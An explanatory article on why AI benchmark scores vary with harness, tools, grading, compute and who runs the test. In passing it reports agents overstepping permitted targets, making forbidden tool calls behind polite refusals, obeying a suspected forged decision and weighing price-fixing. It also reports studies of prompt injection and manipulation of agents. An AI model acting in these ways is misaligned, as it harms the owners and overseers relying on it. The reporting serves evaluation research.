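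A much larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in its standard harness and 99.9% with a second set-up, a Provider Adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The runs also differed in reasoning effort, but the lower-scoring run used the maximum, so extra reasoning is unlikely to explain the higher score.

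OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, reports the 99.9% score and describes the test as saturated, meaning there is almost nothing left to gain. This fairly describes what Astra can do in the more favourable set-up, but the score is a poor basis for comparing Astra with Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, unless Opus 5 had equally favourable software around it. Astra's two results differ by 37 points, more than the 22-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test.

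Some testers deliberately measure the model and harness together. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a coding index in which each model runs in its own maker's harness. Fable 5.1 led with 70 in Claude Code, and Astra scored 67 in Codex. A programmer choosing between the two products can use these scores directly, but a company that wants to put one of the models into its own software can't, because the three-point lead might come from Claude Code rather than the model.

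Developers also change their harnesses when they change their models. OpenAI updated Codex when it released Astra, and reports that the two together finish web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination. Customers get the full speedup, but the figure doesn't show how much of it came from the new model.

### When another model answers

A harness can also send part of a test to a different model. Fable 5 has safety filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and when they flag a message, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. In Anthropic's FrontierBench runs, the filters were triggered in 26% of Fable 5's attempts.

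A model's score depends on how testers count refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam despite refusing 9% of the questions. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer, the model got about 58% of the rest right. If Opus 4.8 had answered the refused questions and got half of them right, the score would have risen to 57.5%. The article says that Fable 5 stayed at or near the top of rankings that counted Opus 4.8's replies, but ranked much lower when testers treated refusals as failures.

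Each method has a sensible use. A biologist who will meet the filters every day needs the score that includes refusals or replacement answers, because it reflects the service they would get. A researcher studying what the underlying model can do needs the score on only the questions it answered, with the warning that the refused ones may have been harder or easier than the rest.

### The same answers, marked differently

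A score can change even when the model's output stays the same. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) collects 37 cases in which two pieces of testing software can give different success rates, costs or running times for comparable evidence. In one case, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under one program and 48.8% under another. The programs differed in how they worded the questions and how they picked the answer out of the model's reply. For Mistral's models, scores differed by up to 24.6 points between the best and worst wording.

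Masters and colleagues also graded the same saved outputs in different ways. The pass rate on MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, dropped from 34.2% to 13.3% under a different definition of a pass. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks when the grader changed.

These are old models, and the researchers were looking for disagreements, so the gaps are not typical. But newer tests have the same problem. DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research questions, uses a language model to grade long reports. In its creators' tests, changing the grader could move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Anthropic found a simpler fault in its own earlier runs of DRACO. The model had to put markers around its final report, and at high reasoning effort it sometimes left them out, so a complete report was scored as empty.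 Anthropic now has the model save the report to a file.

The way testers count crashed runs can also change a score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60, fails 30 and crashes on ten. It scores 60% if the tester counts crashes as failures, but 67% if the tester leaves them out. Masters and colleagues checked 50 popular collections of testing and training software and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped such runs without any visible count. The 60% is more useful to a café owner who wants an agent to order milk, because the milk won't arrive if the agent crashes partway through the order.

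The researchers propose that anyone who publishes a score should also publish a "rollout card" containing a full record of what the agent did, the rule used to score it, and a list of what that rule ignored. Others could then rescore the same runs without paying for new ones. Because full records might expose private data or test answers, publishers could withhold parts if they list what is missing and why.

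### More access, more to lose

A model that answers exam questions without tools can do no worse than give a wrong answer, even if a stranger persuades it of something absurd. If a user adds a search tool, false web pages can mislead it. With email, it can forward private messages, and with a payment card, it can pay a fraudster. Opus 5's no-tools score of 56.3% is the same whichever tools the user adds, so it doesn't measure these risks.

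The tools-allowed score doesn't measure that risk either. Nobody plants false pages for the agent to find during Humanity's Last Exam. The testers also remove pages with leaked answers because they know roughly where to find them, but a café owner can't block a fake wholesaler's website that went up last night. In SEA, the social engineering benchmark, the attacker benefits from the same phone, password and payment tools that make the agent useful.

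Whether an extra tool is worth having depends on how much more the agent can do with it and how much the owner could lose through it. Suppose a payment card lets a shop's agent complete 58 jobs in 100 instead of 50, and each completed job is worth $10. The card then earns the owner an extra $80 per 100 jobs. If a fraudster gets $500 out of the agent through the card once in every 1,000 jobs, the average loss is $50 per 100 jobs, and the card is still worth having. If it happens once in every 500 jobs, the loss is $100, and it isn't. A benchmark that reports only the rise from 50 to 58 would make the card look worthwhile in both cases.

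What an agent writes can also differ from what it does with its tools. Masters and colleagues re-examined published records from GAP, a project on tool safety, and found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 20.6% of the responses GAP had certified as safe. A shop's agent could likewise write a polite refusal to a suspicious customer and still send the refund.

Giving an agent access creates some risk even when nobody is trying to deceive it. OpenAI tested whether models facing a hard or impossible task go beyond the targets they have permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging for Astra, but it comes from the company that sells the model. An agent that respects its limits when left alone may also still exceed them if a fraudster persuades it to.

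### Choosing the right setting

The no-tools setting is best for measuring how much a model knows and how well it reasons, for example when comparing two generations of the same model. It is a poor guide to which model will do better research for a client, because the model will have a search engine when it does that work.

A company building its own agent should compare models with the same tools in the same harness, preferably the one it plans to use. Someone buying a finished product, such as Claude Code or Codex, should look at results from that product, including any refusals and replacement answers. Both may also want to check which version of the harness the tester used, since an update can change the result.

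To find out whether customers can persuade an agent to give away stock, a shop owner has to test it with the same mailbox, spending limit and power to change prices that it will have at work. The test also has to include someone who is trying to get something for free.

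## How much does extra computation change a score?

A tester can change a score by using more computation on each task, even with the same model, tools and harness. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of a set of puzzles with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024.

The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

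### Ways to spend more

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Developers usually offer this as a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low, high and max. Claude Opus 4.8 has five levels, which influence how much it reasons, but the model still determines the amount for each request, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*.

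A tester can also ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives the o3 preview, which had separate settings for effort and number of attempts, as an example of this repeated sampling.

A selector picks the best answer instead of the most common one. For a programming task, the selector can be a set of automatic tests. For a business plan, it has to be a person or another model, and either may choose badly.

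*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write and test programs for the same puzzle in separate workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together, so we can't tell how much the teamwork added.

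### When a vote helps

Suppose each question has two possible answers and a model is right 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently, the majority is right when at least three answers are right:

10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2 + 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 0.6^5 ≈ 0.68

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, taking the majority vote of five independent answers raises its score to about 68%. But voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, so if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its score to about 32%. With 25 answers, the two scores become about 85% and 15%.

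Voting is less risky when there are many possible answers. If a model solves a grid puzzle 40% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote when the wrong answers are all different, but it loses if the model misreads the rule in the same way whenever it fails.

A perfect selector would do far better than a vote, because it needs only one right answer among the attempts. For the model that is right 40% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in five attempts (its pass@5) is 92%, compared with 32% for the two-option vote. Extra attempts therefore help most on tasks where somebody can recognise a correct answer.

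These figures assume independent attempts, but real attempts come from the same model reading the same question, so whatever misled it once will probably mislead it again. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60%, but five votes raise this only to 63%. Voting adds nothing if the model always gets the same questions wrong.

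A model can miss nearly the same tasks in two runs at different effort levels. According to the task-by-task results in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model missed four of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public tasks at High effort, and the same four plus one more at Max. If the misses had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.05 tasks.

The extra effort helped more on the 120 public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Max solved eight of the 11 tasks that High missed, but it also missed a few that High solved, so some of the gain may be luck.

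### The o3 preview and the o3 that people could buy

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that before o3, the best language model's score on ARC-AGI-1 had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. The o3 preview was therefore a large advance even with six attempts per task. The high-compute run made 1,024 attempts per task and used about 172 times as much computation as the six-attempt run.

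OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. The table compares the two versions on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set of 100 tasks, with the costs ARC Prize lists.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| Released o3-pro, high effort | 59.3% | $4.16 |
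| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | – |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | – |

At these prices, the preview's high-compute run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller run and solved about 12 more tasks, or roughly $38,000 per extra task. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a task. Even with 1,024 attempts, the preview failed about 9% of the public tasks, including many that are easy for people.

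The cost figures are less certain than the scores because ARC Prize had to assume a price for a model that was not for sale. Its later comparison of reasoning systems gives $200 per task for the six-attempt run, not $26. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reports a much higher estimate for the high-compute run than the current $4,560. For each run, the estimates assume different prices for the same computation. Token counts are a better basis for comparing the two runs. The six-attempt run used 33.5 million tokens, and the high-compute run used 5.7 billion.

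The released o3 was much cheaper than the preview and scored below its 87.5%, but we can't attribute the lower score to reduced computation alone. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but did not train the released version directly on them.

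In the first attempt to test the released o3 at high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those were right. If the missing answers had counted as wrong, its score would have been about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be easier. The 60.8% in the table comes from a later test.

### Current models at different effort levels

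By November 2026, many leading models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and more than 90% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Those scores leave little room for extra computation to help. ARC-AGI-3 is a more useful test because it puts agents into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. Its score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it needs.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six effort levels in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The costs are for the whole set of games, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

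| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

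Effort made a large difference to scores in the standard harness but almost none in the Provider Adapter, where even Astra's lowest score was 34 points above its best in the standard harness. Changing the harness would therefore have raised Astra's score far more than increasing the effort.

More effort per move also usually made the whole run cheaper, probably because an agent that works out a game's rules early needs fewer moves, and every move costs money. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the startup Poetiq suggested something similar about GPT-5.2, whose highest setting probably cost less per puzzle than the one below it because it reached correct answers faster. It is harder to explain why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort in the standard harness.

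The harness still affects newer models' scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% in the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%.

Opus 4.8's results on ARC-AGI-2 show the more familiar pattern, in which extra effort costs more and gradually stops helping. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.2% at low effort ($1.68 a task), 71.7% at medium ($2.39), and 72.1% at high ($2.74). Each extra task solved costs about $7.50 when moving from low to medium effort, and about $85 when moving from medium to high. The gain from medium to high is only half a task in a set of 120, which could easily be luck.

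### Reading a score against its cost

A buyer can't tell from a score alone whether the model is better or the tester just spent more. In December 2025 the best single commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. ARC Prize reported that Poetiq's system, which used Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly revised its answers, scored 54% at $30 a task. Poetiq's system cost nearly 14 times as much to run, so its higher score doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro is the stronger model.

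A chart can plot cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. Each point is one model at one effort level, and a line joins the levels of the same model. The steeper the line, the more the score rises with extra spending. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically level off as reasoning time increases, although Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that more effort doesn't always cost more.

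A buyer can ignore any option if another system is both cheaper and scores higher. On ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 at high effort beat o3-pro by 1.5 points at about an eighth of the cost. That lead is too small to prove that o3 was more accurate, but buyers had no reason to pay more for o3-pro on these puzzles. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, and the best choice among them depends on the buyer's budget and how serious a mistake would be.

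Which of Opus 4.8's three effort levels is cheapest overall depends on how much a failed task costs to fix. If a person has to fix every failure at $20 each, the average total cost per task (the model's fee plus $20 times its failure rate) is $9.24 at low effort, $8.06 at medium and $8.32 at high. If each failure costs $5, low effort is cheapest, and if it costs $100, high effort is narrowly cheapest. A bakery sorting its photos and a bank checking its payments could therefore sensibly choose different settings.

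The last few points of a benchmark score are often expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that raising Claude Fable 5.1 from its lowest effort setting to its highest multiplied its token use by 11 and raised its score on the company's general index from 58 to 66. The final step, from extra high to max, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. That point may be worth the money to a developer who wants to rank first, but it probably isn't for most customers.

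Cost figures also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had come out eleven weeks earlier.

Another way to make scores comparable is to limit spending in advance. ARC Prize's public competition strictly limits each team's computation, so a team can't win simply by spending more. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025, at $0.20 a task, to 91.25% in 2026.

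### When more reasoning earned less

On Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.8 did so badly at Max effort that Andon Labs reran the test at other levels. It did much better at High, where it used about a fifth as many reasoning tokens and the software condensed the model's history less than half as often.

Andon Labs hypothesizes that Opus 4.8 keeps information in context for longer at High because its reasoning fills the context window more slowly. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose a day's trading at High produces 1,000 tokens, of which 700 are messages and tool results and 300 are reasoning. With five times as much reasoning, the total becomes 2,200, so the window fills more than twice as fast. The agent would then reason more about today's prices but might no longer have last month's delivery record in context.

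The hypothesis has not yet been tested directly. Andon Labs could run Opus 4.8 at Max with a larger context window, or remove old reasoning from the history before removing anything else. If lost memory is the cause, either change should bring the balance closer to the one at High. If the balance stays low, the extra reasoning may be leading the model to bad decisions, such as its "premium positioning" for Coke.

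Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5's balances were in roughly the same range at every effort level, so Opus 4.8's improvement at High does not hold for all agents that run shops. The memory hypothesis could still be true, because Fable 5 may have generated less extra text at Max or kept better notes.

Extra reasoning sometimes prevents an agent from answering. Opus 4.8 couldn't complete ARC-AGI-2 at Max because its requests timed out. The released o3 had likewise failed to return most of its answers at high effort. When o3 did answer, its wrong answers tended to use more tokens than its right ones, probably because hard tasks take longer and produce more errors, not because long reasoning caused the mistakes. On the tasks o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

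### Does reasoning longer make a model harder to manipulate?

A model that reasons before it acts has more chances to notice that something is wrong. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without specially training them against the attacks. More reasoning made the models more robust across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero.

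The researchers also found important exceptions where extra reasoning didn't help. But the overall result was encouraging, because a developer could use the same defense against many attacks without knowing their form in advance.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more computation also made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust. They controlled how long each model reasoned with a simple method called budget forcing. But when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, more computation consistently made the models less robust.

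A longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to write down something it should keep private, even if its final answer is a refusal. If every 1,000 tokens of reasoning carried an independent 1% chance of revealing a password, the risk over 10,000 tokens would be almost 10%. The owner of a shop agent should therefore keep its reasoning out of the customer chat, especially when it runs at high effort.

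*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that the benefit varies because extra computation helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning added more protection to models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size did not explain the results. A developer would then get more protection from the same extra computation by first training the model on attacks, even lightly.

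In Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Opus 4.8, extended reasoning made the model less vulnerable in coding but more vulnerable in browser use, which is consistent with the idea that the benefit depends on the setting. Without extended reasoning, the model was about equally vulnerable in both settings, so its starting robustness alone can't explain the difference. The coding attacks may have been more similar to its training data, but the attacks in the two settings also differed in other ways.

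None of these experiments tests an agent against a fraudster with a believable story. Reasoning can expose a contradiction between two emails, but an agent can't tell whether a wholesaler exists without checking. Reasoning can also produce excuses. Claudius and Seymour discussed a board decision they suspected was forged, then obeyed it. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

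Having several copies of an agent vote on a payment may not help much. Suppose each copy accepts a certain scam 40% of the time and a legitimate request 90% of the time. If five copies judged independently, a majority vote would approve the scam 32% of the time and the legitimate request 99% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would reduce scam approvals to 1%, but legitimate approvals would fall to 59%. A story that fools one copy will often fool the others, so in practice both rules would stop fewer scams than these figures imply.

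The SEA benchmark could answer this more directly. Researchers could run the same scams and legitimate requests against one model at several effort levels, and record the losses, refusals and cost. They should also count how often the agent phones someone to check the story, because it could use its whole reasoning budget on the fraudster's email without calling anyone.

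## Do developers' scores hold up under independent testing?

A company that tests its own model usually picks the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts, and a high score brings it customers. Outsiders can check its claims in several ways, and each catches different mistakes.

In an independent replication, an outsider reruns the same test under the same stated conditions. If a developer reports that its agent completed 80 of 100 tasks and the outsider gets 79, the developer probably ran the test and counted the results properly. But the rerun can't show whether the tasks were good or whether the model had seen the answers in training.

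An outsider can also write a new test of the same ability, as Epoch AI did using its staff's work. New tasks protect against leaked answers, but a lower score doesn't prove the developer wrong, because the new tasks may be harder. In an audit, the outsider examines evidence that only the developer has, such as internal records, and judges whether it supports the developer's conclusions.

### Eight models on one science test

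Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results for eight models released up to 2025.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
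| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. However, its check could have caught only large exaggerations. With these standard errors, a gap had to reach about four to six points to be significant, and leading models' scores often differ by less than that. That threshold is probably too high, because the standard errors allow for chance in which questions the test contains, even though Epoch and the developers used the same questions.

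Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. If developers had no tendency to report high scores, six or more of the seven would still report higher ones by chance about one time in 16. Developers' scores may be slightly high, but the difference is too small to matter to most buyers. It could come from developers knowing how to get the best out of their own models.

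### GPT-6 Astra's scores from two testers

The table compares some scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra with those from Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of technical computer tasks, once for its general index and once in OpenAI's Codex harness. DeepSWE is a test of software engineering.

| Test | Model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis, general index | Artificial Analysis, Codex |
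|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 40% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52% | – |
| DeepSWE | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | – | 68% |
| DeepSWE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | – | 72% |

OpenAI's Terminal-Bench score for Astra holds up well, since it falls between the two independent scores. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra led Fable 5.1 by seven points, compared with the two points OpenAI found.

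The largest gap is six points, for Astra on DeepSWE. The scores come without margins of error, so we have to estimate them. If each tester had run 100 tasks once each, a score near 70% would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. A six-point gap could then easily be due to chance. If both testers had run every task several times, the margin would be much smaller and the gap would probably be real.

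OpenAI and Artificial Analysis also differ on whether Astra improved on its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI scored Astra slightly higher than Sol at software engineering, while Artificial Analysis scored it four points lower.

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level, which could explain part of the difference. If a model is equally good at six effort levels and each score has a standard error of three points, the best of the six will be almost four points too high on average. The bias is usually smaller in practice because models perform better at some effort levels than at others. Testers who run only one level avoid this bias.

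In the same announcement, OpenAI says that Astra received extra instructions on FrontierCode, another programming test, to write clean code and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it didn't optimise them for the test. Without a run that omits these instructions, we can't tell how much they contributed to Astra's four-point lead over Sol. But OpenAI also published results that made Astra look bad, such as its low score on Humanity's Last Exam.

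Some scores appear to disagree only because they come from different versions of a test. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of business tasks, while Artificial Analysis reports 69% on its own version. Sol's two scores are further apart, at 18.1% and 60%. Astra scores higher than Sol on both versions, but the percentages from one version can't be used to check those from the other.

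Independent testers also change their tests. In version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' general index, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 on 4 September, and five days later it reported 53 for both Fable 5.1 and Astra, and 47 for Sol. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to six without any change to either model. By November the index had reached version 5, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65. This is slightly below Fable 5.1's 65.7 on version 4.1.1, but the two scores come from different sets of tests, so they don't show a decline.

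Developers sometimes check one another's scores. Vellum, a software company, reproduces Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether an agent can carry out a scientific investigation. Anthropic reports 24.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 29.0% for Claude Opus 5, while OpenAI reports 21.4% and 30.0%. These differences are smaller than the standard errors, which are 3.5 to 4.5 points, so they could easily be due to chance. The companies' figures for Fable 5.1 and Sol are identical to the decimal, which suggests that somebody copied them and that matching scores are not always evidence of replication.

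### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch hadn't repeated OpenAI's test, so its result didn't prove that OpenAI had exaggerated, though many people thought it did. Epoch tested the released o3, which was a different model from the preview OpenAI had tested. OpenAI had also used much more computation than an ordinary user would, and probably a stronger harness. The question sets differed too, with 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's. Epoch's figure was a better guide to what customers would get, but it couldn't confirm or refute OpenAI's 25%, because outsiders never had access to the preview under the same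 conditions.

Trust was already low because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. A developer with this kind of access can benefit even without training on the answers, for example by using the problems to decide which version of a model to release.

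Epoch AI has since been more open about who can see its problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest ones, Epoch says that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and that Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. So it solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI had. If OpenAI had trained it on the answers, we would expect the opposite. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, but they are good evidence against a large one.

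Epoch later fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, which raised scores but left the rankings broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Both of o3's scores came from earlier versions, so they probably understated its ability somewhat.

Developers' and outsiders' figures are now easier to compare on the corrected problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier in Epoch's own harness at maximum effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives Fable 5 87.8%, which rounds to the same score, but OpenAI may have used Epoch's result.

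### Meta's Llama 4 and LMArena

LMArena ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors, who ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The version that ranked second was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

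Maverick's ordinary benchmark score held up much better. The 69.8% that Meta reported on GPQA Diamond was only one standard error above Epoch's result.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release, and that companies could choose which results to publish. They also argued that the largest companies received far more of the voting data than others, which helped them train models to please LMArena's voters.

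Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even if they are all equally good. If 27 identical models each get a rating with a standard error of ten points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures and said that any company could test several versions. It also argued that a lucky early result fades because the ranking keeps collecting votes after a model's release. New votes are a good safeguard against luck, but not against tuning a model to please voters. If voters really do prefer one of the 27 versions, perhaps because it is chattier, new votes will confirm its lead on LMArena, but that lead may mean little to someone who wants the model to check invoices.

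LMArena updated its policies after the Llama 4 dispute, but such rules help only if a company submits the model it sells. Buyers can protect themselves by checking that the version name in the ranking matches the one on the price list.

### What forty technical reports contain

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. In eight reports, the developers reran the competing models under one set-up, and in 22 they copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports.

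Developers sometimes have to copy a rival's score because they can't run its model. But a copied score may differ from a new one because the test conditions were different. Mistral avoided this problem in its Mistral 7B report by rerunning every rival model in its own test software. The report also mentioned an independent human evaluation.

Only four of the 40 reports gave results from more than one training run, and none of the 26 published since 2024 did. Training the same model twice can produce different scores by chance, so readers can't tell how much of a small improvement was luck. A second full training run can be very expensive, but Türkoğlu points out that a developer can at least say it did only one.

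Language models read and coded the reports, and no human has checked their work. A script confirmed that every quotation they relied on was in the report, and the two main coders agreed fairly well about third-party tests and reruns. The sample leaves out 80 model designs with no linked paper, which are the least documented, so practices among open-weight developers as a whole may be worse than these figures suggest.

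However, outsiders can test an open-weight model any time after its release, even if its report contains no outside evaluation. The eight in 40 therefore understates how many of these models outsiders have tested. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Meet Users* that people who discuss models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, sometimes struggle to reproduce reported results. But benchmarking came up only 12 times in the 662 discussions they read, so this is weak evidence about how often reruns fail.

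### Errors that a rerun repeats

A model that has memorised the answers will score well no matter who runs the test. An independent rerun can therefore confirm a score that is weak evidence of the model's ability.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this problem in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

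ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval (programming problems) and 80.1% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In one case it copied a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
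|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but this calculation is too harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. We calculate from the published figures that it got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K questions right and about 86% of the rest. If it hadn't memorised any of the rest, the leak would have raised its GSM8K score by only about five points. But the researchers could detect only questions that the model recited in full, so it may have memorised more. ERNIE's score is therefore unreliable, but we can't tell how much it overstates the model's ability.

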